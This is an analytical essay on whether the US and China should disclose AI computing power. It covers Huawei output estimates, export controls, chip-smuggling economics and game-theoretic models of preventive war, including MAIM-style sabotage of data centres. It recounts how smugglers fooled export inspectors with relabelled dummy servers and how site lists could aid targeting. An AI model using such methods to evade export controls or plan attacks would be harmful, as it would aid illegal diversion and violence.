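Six months later the White House approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that John Moolenaar quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* notes that, according to other reports, Huawei planned to make 600,000 that year. The officials also judged that Huawei's CloudMatrix, a system of 384 chips, performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system. If Huawei was about to supply China anyway, withholding American chips would only shield Huawei from competition at home. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said the aim was to take market share from Huawei with "lagging"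 chips (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for the evidence. He conceded that the CloudMatrix beat Nvidia's system but pointed out that it used more than five times as many chips, so it was weak evidence of how much compute China could produce in total. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire tested the White House's view under generous assumptions. He found that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, double his median case, they would provide only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's output. In a later analysis for Epoch AI, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, halfway between McGuire's two cases.

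| Source of the estimate | Huawei's output | Policy it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 chips in 2025 | Keep the controls and spend more on enforcing them |
| White House officials, December 2025 | "A few million" in 2026 | Sell the H200 to China |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 in 2025 and 1 million in 2026 | Keep the controls |
| Somala and Bye, September 2026 | 1.5 million in 2026 | None |

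The two official figures cover different years, so both could be right only if production rose at least tenfold in between. But the number of chips mattered less than the argument suggested. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 50 per cent more chips than in McGuire's median case, and still find that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power. That puts Huawei's output at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, the same share McGuire reached with his generous assumptions.

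If Beijing had declared Huawei's output and Washington had believed it, the dispute over the "few million" would have ended, but the dispute over the CloudMatrix would have continued because it concerned what to measure. Disclosure might also have hardened American policy even as it reduced fear of Huawei. The higher estimate made Washington more willing to sell chips, so proof that Huawei was weak would have strengthened the case for refusing.

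The approval had little immediate effect. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia disclosed in August that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). China had earlier refused a weaker Nvidia chip. McGuire thought it far more likely that Beijing was bargaining for better chips than that it didn't understand how short of chips its own companies were. If he is right, China already knows its own position well, and its refusals reveal little about how it would react to American figures.

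Huang still argues that a complete ban would strengthen Chinese chip makers. He has a financial interest in avoiding one, since he has estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion.

### Whether a wide lead steadies a rivalry

The argument so far has been that disclosure would remove false fears. A bolder version holds that a wide lead is itself stabilizing, so showing it would help even if it surprised nobody. *2028* (2026), a policy essay by the American AI developer Anthropic, comes close to this position, although it does not propose a declaration.

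Anthropic argues that if Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will be tempted to release new models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. It therefore wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it says would avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". It also expects a large American advantage to deter aggression and improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

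This argument concerns the lead in model capability, which a compute declaration would not show. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, even though the gap in compute is already wide. A declaration would confirm the compute gap without changing the narrower gap in capability. If American developers hurry because Chinese models are close behind, a reassuring chip count may not slow them down. They also compete with one another, and a Chinese declaration would not reduce that competition.

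Anthropic has a commercial interest in its conclusion. It competes with Chinese model developers and asks Washington to tighten chip controls, stop rivals from training on the outputs of American models, and promote American AI exports, all of which would help its business. Its reasoning may still be right, but the claim that a lead calms the rivalry needs independent support. The essay offers a scenario for 2028 rather than evidence that past leads had this effect.

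The opposing view is that a visible lead provokes the state that lacks it. Chan reports that the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei, followed by the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese leadership. He compares the resulting drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project. A defender of disclosure can answer that Beijing was reacting to the loss of its supplies, which would have hurt it even without a published total of computing power. Anthropic adds that China's main industrial programmes for chips began years before the controls. Both points have some force, and Chan also dates China's ambitions in the industry to well before the restrictions. But Anthropic also hopes that the lead will give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing. Beijing has little reason to find that leverage calming, and it would learn from an official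 American figure how much leverage Washington had.

### If the gap is already public

An official declaration could lower the high estimate of China's computing power, which published research has not done because so little is certain about smuggling. That is the best reply to the fair doubt that an official figure would add anything to Epoch AI's public estimates. In the Huawei dispute, public estimates did not settle the question even within the US government. The White House adopted a figure well above most published ones, and officials who doubted it had no Chinese statement to cite against it.

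This argument applies mainly to China's stock of AI computing power, since the American stock is easier to estimate. Most of the calming effect would therefore have to come from a declaration by China, which is behind and has more to hide.

### If nobody can check the figure

A declaration also has to be believed, and Fearon's model shows why that is difficult. In the model, one state makes an announcement before the other decides how much to demand. If the first state can say anything without penalty, and a certain message would lead the second to demand less, then every first state, weak or strong, will send that message. The second state knows this, so it learns nothing from the message. If Washington would relax after hearing that China had few chips, Beijing would declare few chips however many it had.

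Huawei's public statements illustrate the problem. Moolenaar wrote that the company had been quick to present the 910C as a competitor to Nvidia's chips. But in the headline of the Reuters article he cited, the company's chief executive accuses the United States of exaggerating Huawei's achievements. Claims of strength suggest that export controls are futile, while claims of weakness suggest that they need not be tighter, so an American official has little reason to take either at face value.

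Fearon's result holds only when the announcement is free, and a government can make one that is not. Suppose that Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China has a large hidden stock. A bare national total, which an honest government and a dishonest one would both be willing to issue, leaves that chance at 10 per cent. Now suppose that China instead lists every site, with its location and number of chips. An honest government would always be willing to do this, but a dishonest one might take the risk only three times in ten, because a satellite image or a defector could expose a missing site. The chance of a hidden stock then falls to about 3 per cent:

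(0.10 × 0.3) ÷ (0.10 × 0.3 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.03

These probabilities are invented, but they show that a declaration can be useful without being fully verifiable, as long as lying is riskier than telling the truth. A figure is also easier to believe when it damages the state declaring it. Global Times reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said in November 2026 that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. A Chinese total that openly included smuggled chips would be credible because it would lead to stricter controls on China.

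## The case that disclosure drives catch-up spending and smuggling

A declaration could make the rivalry worse even if both governments believe it. Suppose Washington and Beijing confirm that the United States has seven times as much AI computing power as China. A Chinese planning ministry could set a target of narrowing the ratio, for example to four to one by 2030. Chinese diplomats could present the gap as proof of the harm that American export controls have done. Huawei and the state telecoms companies could cite it when they ask for money, and a finance ministry can dismiss a foreign research group's estimate more easily than a figure its own government has signed.

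This argument predicts an information effect, in which China spends more because it has learned, or can no longer deny, how far behind it is. But Chinese companies would also spend more if they could not get the chips they wanted, whatever the size of the gap between the two countries. Disclosure would not directly cause this scarcity effect, because it does not change the supply of chips. Most of the evidence that China is racing to catch up fits both explanations.

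### What China has done so far

In April 2026 China's leadership made computing one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. In July the state planning commission said it expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In June, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* had reported that officials were drafting a $295 billion programme of data centres, which state telecoms companies would run and government debt and state funds would mainly pay for. The two figures may overlap. Even 4 trillion yuan over five years is less than the $725 billion that Bloomberg says American companies are setting aside for AI in 2026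 alone.

Bloomberg describes the programme's aim as surpassing the United States. The planning commission cited raising domestic demand and steadying economic growth, and it expects even more investment, 5 trillion yuan, in underground pipes. Governments do not always give their real reasons, but such a stimulus programme could have gone ahead even if the United States had not been ahead.

Beijing is also pooling its existing computing power through a national platform that is connecting computing services in 31 provincial-level regions. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts the country's AI capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year. That equals about 1.1 million or 2.2 million H100e, depending on the numerical precision, which the article does not give. The article presents the total as an achievement,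 without comparing it with the United States. An official US–China ratio would make the same total look like a shortfall, so a declaration might change the domestic argument even if Chinese experts already knew its contents.

Private spending has grown too. Alibaba's capital expenditure reached 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 60 per cent from a year earlier, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. State investors have backed younger companies. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang counts hundreds of billions of yuan committed to AI ventures over about eighteen months and argues that Beijing is repeating a method it used for solar panels and electric cars.

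The pressure to buy Chinese chips is harder to explain as a response to the ratio. Reuters' *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that in 2025 the government told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. The draft programme would reserve at least 80 per cent of its technology for local suppliers. Beijing has also withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Those chips would have added 600,000 H100e, about a third of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to improve its ratio quickly would have let them in. Beijing may have been bargaining for something better, as McGuire suspected when Beijing refused an earlier chip, but it seems more worried about depending on foreign chips than about having a low total.

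### Stargate, export controls and the problem of timing

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. This is the closest recent event to a public American declaration of computing power, although it described future spending rather than installed chips. A month later Alibaba announced plans to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

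Alibaba's announcement may not have been a response to Stargate. China had set up a 60-billion-yuan state fund for AI on 17 January, four days before Stargate, so Stargate could not have caused that fund. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a model whose success made investment in Chinese AI far more attractive. Washington had also published sweeping new limits on chip exports the week before. The dates do not show whether Alibaba was responding to Stargate, DeepSeek, the export rules or its own customers, and a company rarely prepares a budget as large as Alibaba's in a month.

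Responses to export controls are easier to identify because they come quickly and replace the particular thing China has lost. In April 2025 Washington began to require licences for the H20. Chinese companies then sharply increased their AI training in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Forbes Ukraine's *Китайські Alibaba та ByteDance тренують ШІ-моделі за кордоном, щоб отримати чипи Nvidia*, which relays a Financial Times report. The Financial Times also found that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July. Epoch AI notes that demand on the grey market appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July, although the national gap had not closed. It is unclear whether that demand recovered after Beijing imposed its own restrictions on the H20.

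The American rule of 16 November 2026 on overseas data centres had a similar effect. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that within about two weeks the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips that year and was considering moving as much as half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals. Yet the scarcity that redirected this money also reduced how much companies could usefully spend, and three of the newspaper's sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

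If a declaration led China to spend more, the same limit on chip supply would apply. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, is working at 98 per cent of capacity, and DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest chips. Chinese companies have ordered about 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 chips, worth some $70 billion, but The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* reports that they expect only about 1 per cent in the coming months because Nvidia cannot make enough. Extra money would therefore mostly raise prices at first. It could add to China's computing power later if it paid for factories, so any race that disclosure started might take years to affect chip counts.

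Beijing adopted the largest Chinese programme, the "six networks", in the first year of a new five-year plan. It did not follow a new American restriction, as Washington had agreed four months earlier to sell the H200. Chan traces the drive for chip independence to earlier controls, and reports that domestic chips had 41 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had 90 per cent or more before 2023. Those controls caused scarcity, but Beijing also learned from them that Washington was willing to cut off its supplies. An American declaration of chip holdings would not have given Beijing that information about American intentions.

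### Developers who already know they are short

The main reply to the fear that disclosure would drive catch-up spending is that the people who would do the spending already know they are behind. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to the smaller amount of computing used to train it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that American computing power was probably 10 to 100 times as large as China's. Most of the estimates discussed earlier are near or below the bottom of that range. If Lin meant the national totals, a declared ratio of 7 to 1 would have shown a smaller gap than he had estimated.

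The complaints became louder after the November rule. "Everyone is actually having less compute, advanced compute, to work with," Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company's shortage could get worse over the next two years. The start-up Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas capacity could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI told The Straits Times that he would rather see the curbs as giving China a "window period to grow ourselves". They all reached these views without relying on an official American total.

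Some of these speakers gain from describing a shortage, since it excuses delays and supports requests for state help. But their behaviour fits their claims, because companies with enough chips do not order millions more than a supplier can deliver. A better objection is that the officials who write the national budget may know nothing about training runs. When they must choose between data centres and water pipes, a simple number such as a signed ratio could settle the matter. The reply therefore works well for companies and less well for ministries, which control only part of the money.

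### Why smuggling pays

A company in Shenzhen buys a smuggled server because it has work for the chips and cannot get them legally, not to narrow China's computing gap with the US. The trade therefore depends mainly on price and risk.

The price of Nvidia's B300 server, which holds eight of its most advanced chips, shows how quickly the reward has grown. In late 2025 the server cost about $500,000 in the United States and 4 million yuan in China, which Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* converts to $589,000. By April 2026 the Chinese price had risen to about $1 million, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) found sellers asking up to $3.4 million in November, five to six times the American price.

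A smuggler who buys servers at cost C and sells those that arrive at price P can break even while losing a share of them equal to:

q = 1 − C ÷ P

| Date | American price | Chinese price | Share a smuggler could lose and still break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $500,000 | $589,000 | 15% |
| April 2026 | $550,000 | $1 million | 45% |
| November 2026 | About $620,000 | Up to $3.4 million | About 82% |

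The American price for November is implied by the midpoint of Ferreira's range. The calculation exaggerates the profit because it leaves out transport, bribes, middlemen and the risk of prison, and because the last row uses the highest asking price. Still, the margin on a single server rose from about $90,000 to as much as $2.8 million in a year.

Successful enforcement caused part of that rise. Industry sources told Reuters that prices jumped after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links a later increase to the crackdown and to a freeze at Chinese customs. By June, servers built around the five-year-old A100 chip had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. When the authorities close one smuggling route, fewer chips may get through, but the remaining smugglers earn more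 on each one.

Selling these chips is not a crime in China, so the legal risk falls mainly on people outside the country. Investigators also tend to act late. Epoch AI points out that detecting a repeat smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier deals while the chips stay in China. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in October 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Californian businessman, alleging that he and others smuggled $300 million worth of servers in 2023 and 2024. The maximum sentence is 20 years, but sentences can be far shorter. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports one of a year and a day.

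Inspections can fail as well. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say brokers sent the real servers to China, then filled a warehouse with thousands of dummies for an American inspector to see. Workers loosened the labels and serial numbers with a hair dryer and moved them to the dummies. One broker pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that Alibaba denies receiving any of the servers. Taiwan indicted nine people in a separate case in September. Prosecutions are increasing, but buyers in Shenzhen could still find a B300 in November.

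### What a declaration would do to smuggled chips

Demand for smuggled chips already exceeds supply, so a declaration would increase smuggling only indirectly. Beijing might respond to an embarrassing ratio by subsidising computing power, which would let companies bid more for chips, or by telling customs officers to let smuggled chips through. The freeze at Chinese customs suggests that Beijing does not currently want foreign chips at any price.

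The more obvious danger for the smugglers is exposure, and a more detailed declaration would expose more. A national total would reveal only the rough scale of smuggling, but a list of sites and chip types would show where the chips were. Since Washington bars the sale of B300s to China, almost any B300 in a declared Chinese data centre must have been smuggled. If the list included serial numbers, investigators could compare them with Nvidia's and Supermicro's sales records to find the first buyer. That would strengthen enforcement in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand even if nobody in China faced charges.

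Many Chinese technology companies already keep Nvidia hardware off their own books because they fear American sanctions, according to The Standard. If Beijing asked for an inventory that it meant to give Washington, owners of smuggled chips would have another reason to leave them out or move them to unlisted sites. Beijing could then sign a false total without knowing it.

Hiding chips limits how they can be used. A single eight-chip server in an office basement can run a model that answers users' questions, but a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, and a site of that size is harder to conceal. A detailed declaration might therefore lead holders of smuggled chips to scatter them and shift some from training to inference. American officials who worry most about advanced models might accept that result, although the declared total would then be less accurate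 than the estimates it was meant to replace.

### How the leading state might respond

Publishing proof that China was far behind could also make Americans complacent, leading companies to invest less or officials to put less effort into enforcement. There is little sign of this so far. Estimates of a wide gap circulated throughout 2026 while American companies planned record spending. A modest slowdown might not be harmful if developers used the time to test their models.

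The opposite response is better documented. The clearest attempt to turn a computing ratio into a policy target was American. Moolenaar proposed holding China to 10 per cent of American capacity. Under such a rule, if China was at the limit and gained another 200,000 H100e, the United States would have to install 2 million more or take some of China's away. Officials already describe the lead as something to defend. When prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges, the head of the Justice Department's national security division said it would enforce the controls "to protect that advantage", according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

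Published estimates may have helped produce the November rule as well. In October the Institute for Progress projected that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, and Washington restricted access to them the following month. As with Stargate, the timing does not prove a link. The rule also followed the brief resignation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of chip sales to China, and some policymakers were already calling overseas rental a loophole. But if estimates from a think tank can help justify new controls, an official Chinese figure could do so more easily.

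### Evidence that would separate the two effects

An information effect should follow the publication of a figure even when the supply of chips has not changed, and its size should depend on how surprising the figure is. It should also appear in ministries that buy no chips and in budget papers that cite the figure. A scarcity effect should follow a ban, a seizure or a production problem, and should be strongest among the companies that lost access. It should fade when supply returns, as it seems to have done when Washington lifted the H20 restriction.

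Grey-market prices are a quick way to test whether disclosure increases demand for chips, because traders quote them continually. If B300 prices rose after a declaration while controls, seizures and legal sales stayed the same, the declaration was probably the cause. Company budgets are a slower test. Moonshot depends heavily on rented computing power, while Alibaba and Tencent are thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. If all three raised their spending by a similar proportion after a declaration, a shortage of computing power would be a poor explanation for the increase.

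The record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that scarcity drives companies more than disclosure does, but it includes no official declaration, so it cannot show how ministries would react to one. Their published statistics might give an early sign. Chinese officials now report the country's computing power and its annual growth. If they began reporting computing power as a share of the American total, that ratio would probably have become a target.

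## The case that disclosure invites preventive action

Extra spending makes sense for Beijing only while it hopes to catch up. If disclosure convinced Chinese leaders that they would fall further behind however much they spent, they might consider damaging the American programme while they still could. Governments that agree completely about their current strength can still fight a preventive war if one of them expects to fall further behind. This risk is missing from the case for disclosure, which rests on the assumption that rivals fight because they disagree about who is stronger.

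### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon calls this other cause the commitment problem. A state that expects to grow stronger would like to promise its rival fair treatment later, since that might prevent an attack now. But once it is stronger, it can get more by breaking the promise, and no court can enforce it. The rival foresees this and may fight while its chances are better, even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept".

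German leaders had such a fear in 1914, when Russia's army was growing quickly. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have gained by pressing harder, and Austria would have had to give way, so the promise would have had little credibility. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

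*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the size and speed of the shift are crucial. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can appease its rival with a concession each year, but if it shifts suddenly, even conceding everything at stake this year may not make up for what the rival will lose later. The expected trend therefore matters more than the gap on the day of a declaration, because a state that is far behind but expects to stay equally far behind gains nothing by acting early.

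### A worked example

Suppose that two states compete each year over a stake worth 1. They value next year's stake at 0.9 of this year's, so holding the whole stake forever is worth 10. Either state can start a conflict, which costs each of them 0.5 and gives the winner the stake for good. A state whose chance of winning is p can therefore expect:

value of fighting = 10p − 0.5

The trailing state would win with probability 0.4 now, so attacking yields 3.5. If it waits, the most that the leading state can concede this year is the whole stake, worth 1. From next year the leading state will concede only what the trailing state could get by fighting, and by then the trailing state's chance of winning will have changed to p′:

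value of waiting = 1 + 0.9 × (10p′ − 0.5)

| Trailing state's later chance of winning | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (no change) | 3.5 | 4.15 | Wait |
| 0.35 | 3.5 | 3.70 | Wait |
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 2.35 | Attack |

The trailing state is indifferent between attacking and waiting when its later chance of winning is about 0.33. Weakness alone gives it no reason to attack, because if its chance were only 0.1 both now and later, attacking would yield 0.5 and waiting would yield up to 1.45.

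If the trailing state's chance of winning a later conflict is 0.2, both states would still prefer dividing the stake permanently to fighting now. If the trailing state kept 38 per cent every year, it would have 3.8 and the leading state 6.2, compared with the 3.5 and 5.5 they expect from fighting now. But by next year the leading state could expect 7.5 from a conflict, so it would no longer accept 6.2.

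The example assumes that the leading state later takes as much as it can. In Powell's version, which is more generous to the trailing state, the leading state takes only the 7.5 it could get by fighting and leaves its rival 2.5. Waiting is then worth 3.25 to the trailing state, still less than attacking. To prevent the attack, the leading state would have to accept less than it could win by force, and its rival would have to believe that it would do so.

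Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could make such a promise believable. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how its AI models behave. They conclude that the promise is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. It is easier if rivals doubt that AI can confer such power, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it against them. A declaration of chips could remove some of the doubt about who is ahead, but it would offer no evidence of restraint.

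The example also assumes that a conflict settles the matter permanently, but an attack on data centres would probably only delay the leading state. If the trailing state's later chance is 0.2, its position falls from 0.35 a year to 0.15, so each year of delay is worth 0.2 before discounting. An attack that set the trailing state back by 0.5 would have to delay the leader by about three years to be worthwhile. An attack can also backfire. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a larger programme in secret.

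### What a declaration would change

A declaration can change the trailing state's estimate of its later chance of winning, though not the chance itself. Suppose Beijing knows that its later chance will be either 0.2 or 0.4, but not which. If it considers the two equally likely, waiting is worth 3.25 on average, which is less than attacking is worth, so it attacks. A declaration that showed which was true would prevent the attack half the time. But if Beijing thinks there is only a one in four chance that the true figure is 0.2, waiting is worth 3.7 and it stays at peace. The same declaration would then lead to an attack in one case out of four.

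The danger of disclosure therefore depends partly on how pessimistic Beijing already is. Disclosure would help if the government was so pessimistic that it was about to act, but could harm relations if it had been optimistic.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, make a stronger argument for openness. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, which a rival may or may not be able to see. In their model, peace prevails if the investment is perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete it before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without firm evidence. The United States and its allies, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

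The American build-up does not fit the visible case well. Companies are openly planning to spend $725 billion this year, and fear of a Chinese attack has evidently not deterred them. Either they do not expect the build-up to shift power enough to provoke an attack, or they do not take the threat seriously. Confirming the number of commercial chips would probably not change that. Secret government clusters are closer to the hidden case, and a declaration that credibly covered them would give Beijing less reason to act on suspicion.

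Learning about a rival's intentions can make war more likely. Powell describes how Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what would satisfy him, then became more willing to fight as it learned that nothing it could accept would be enough. Beijing would learn little about American intentions from a count of chips, but it might learn more from the talks around the count, especially if American officials boasted of the leverage they expected to gain.

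### Whether China expects to fall further behind

The outlook for Chinese chip production could give China reason to fear decline. Huawei's annual output of AI computing power is already less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI estimates that the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei lacks access to foreign memory chips.

This forecast covers one company's production. China's total computing power would change more slowly, because Chinese companies will keep the chips they own and get new ones from other domestic makers, from abroad and from smugglers. The forecast could be wrong if Chinese firms learn to make better memory or if Washington relaxes its controls. Huawei itself plans large improvements in performance by 2030.

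A rival could learn little about 2028 from a single declaration of chips in hand. Updates every six months, like those under START, would reveal a trend, as would an exchange of production plans. But Beijing already knows more than outsiders about Huawei's factories, and it can follow Nvidia's sales in the company's accounts. The size of an American government programme would be most likely to surprise it.

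The preventive argument works only if a loss of compute also means a loss of power. In the example, China's chance of winning would have to fall from 0.4 to below 0.33. No known rule converts chips into such a probability. America's wide lead in compute has so far produced a much narrower lead in the quality of its models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.

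Nuclear weapons weaken the connection further. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. China could then lose its ability to retaliate. But Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods. Patell and Guest also think it is far from clear that AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. The leading state would first have to be sure of surviving its rivals' retaliation.

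Nuclear weapons also raise the cost of conflict far above what the example assumes. If conflict cost more than 3, the trailing state would do better to wait even if it expected to get nothing after this year. A nuclear war would surely cost more than three years of whatever the two governments are disputing. This reasoning would fail if Beijing feared something worse than losing the dispute, such as the destruction of its government or country. Patell and Guest argue that a perceived threat of this kind could tempt rivals to act even if the technology could never make that threat real.

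Beijing might also overestimate how much of America's computing power Washington controls. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The analysts consistently treated the abilities of DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, as part of American state power. Analysts who think this way could read a declaration listing Google's 5 million H100e as a statement of government strength.

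There is little evidence that Chinese leaders currently see the trend as a threat to their survival. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, and suggest that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that expects to grow stronger through manufacturing and robotics also has reason to wait, but that does not guarantee peace. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models of Fearon and Powell predict rising states will avoid war, yet Germany and Japan entered the Second World War while both weak and rising.

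### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of preventive action could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe such an arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

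Under MAIM, a state that aggressively seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert interference, move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike data centres with missiles. If every state expects this, none should try. Unlike a state retaliating for a nuclear strike, the saboteur would be attacking a rival that has not attacked anyone, because of what it thinks the rival's AI project will lead to.

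That judgement requires good information. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A breakthrough in training methods may not be visible outside the laboratory, so a rival could discover it too late, or attack a project that was making no progress. A compute declaration would show the hardware available for such a project, but not how that hardware was being used.

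*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the related problem of where the red line lies. A developer cannot know how to avoid an attack if nobody can say which activity will bring one. It also argues that sabotage may not stop progress, and that deterrence is likely to be volatile given such high stakes and so much uncertainty. A declared limit on chips could provide a clearer line, though it would only approximate what states fear.

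Another criticism, made by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that covert sabotage could stop working as data centres become better protected and AI improves surveillance. If cyberattacks failed too, a state could threaten only missile strikes, which they think would make the situation dangerously unstable. A state that expected sabotage and cyberattacks to stop working would also have a reason to use them early.

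Katzke and Futerman cite evidence for this danger in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), from a war game that modelled a race to superintelligence. The states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, though players risk much less than real leaders. According to the passage they quote, the losing states fought because no existing treaty guaranteed their autonomy once the winner used its system. Such a treaty would address the commitment problem, which a count of chips could not do.

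Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, threats of sabotage will appear whether or not anyone approves of MAIM, so governments should make them as stable as possible. MIRI accepts that states are unlikely to stand by. To make observation easier, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more transparent data centres. They respond to the concern about escalation by treating missile strikes as a last resort, after less violent methods.

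The reply is more convincing about motive than about stability. A government may well want to sabotage a threatening project, but MAIM works only if it can also recognise the project in time, stop it and avoid a wider war. Experts disagree greatly about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

### When a list of data centres would steady deterrence

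More visibility could make a preventive attack less tempting by allowing a state to wait. If Beijing could see American data centres and knew it could still disrupt them in two years, it would have less reason to act today. Fearon similarly argues that the declining state in his model attacks because its bargaining power will fall, so anything that preserves its ability to resist later removes the motive. In the worked example, a reliable means of sabotage might keep China's later chance at 0.35 instead of 0.2.

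The same information would help an attacker. A national total is useless for targeting, but an attacker could tell from a list of sites, with their locations and numbers of chips, which buildings matter most. The START memorandum gave the coordinates of missile bases, but neither superpower could disarm the other by striking them, because each could still retaliate, mainly from submarines. Data centres, by contrast, are large, unprotected and dependent on outside electricity.

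Much of this list is already public. Anyone can find Colossus 2 on a map, and analysts have used satellite images to measure Huawei's site at Horinger. A declaration would help an attacker mainly if it revealed government clusters or showed which ordinary-looking buildings housed the most important work. States could reduce the danger by exchanging regional totals rather than coordinates, although those totals would be harder to check.

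How much this matters depends on the advantage of striking first. Powell calculates how large that advantage must be to rule out any agreement that both sides would keep. If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake and both states are patient, each state's chance of winning need only be about 11 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when its rival does.

Bombing a data centre probably would not give an attacker that advantage, because the victim would still have its missiles and hackers and could attack the attacker's data centres in return. The advantage would be larger if the AI systems in the bombed data centres also controlled the victim's defences.

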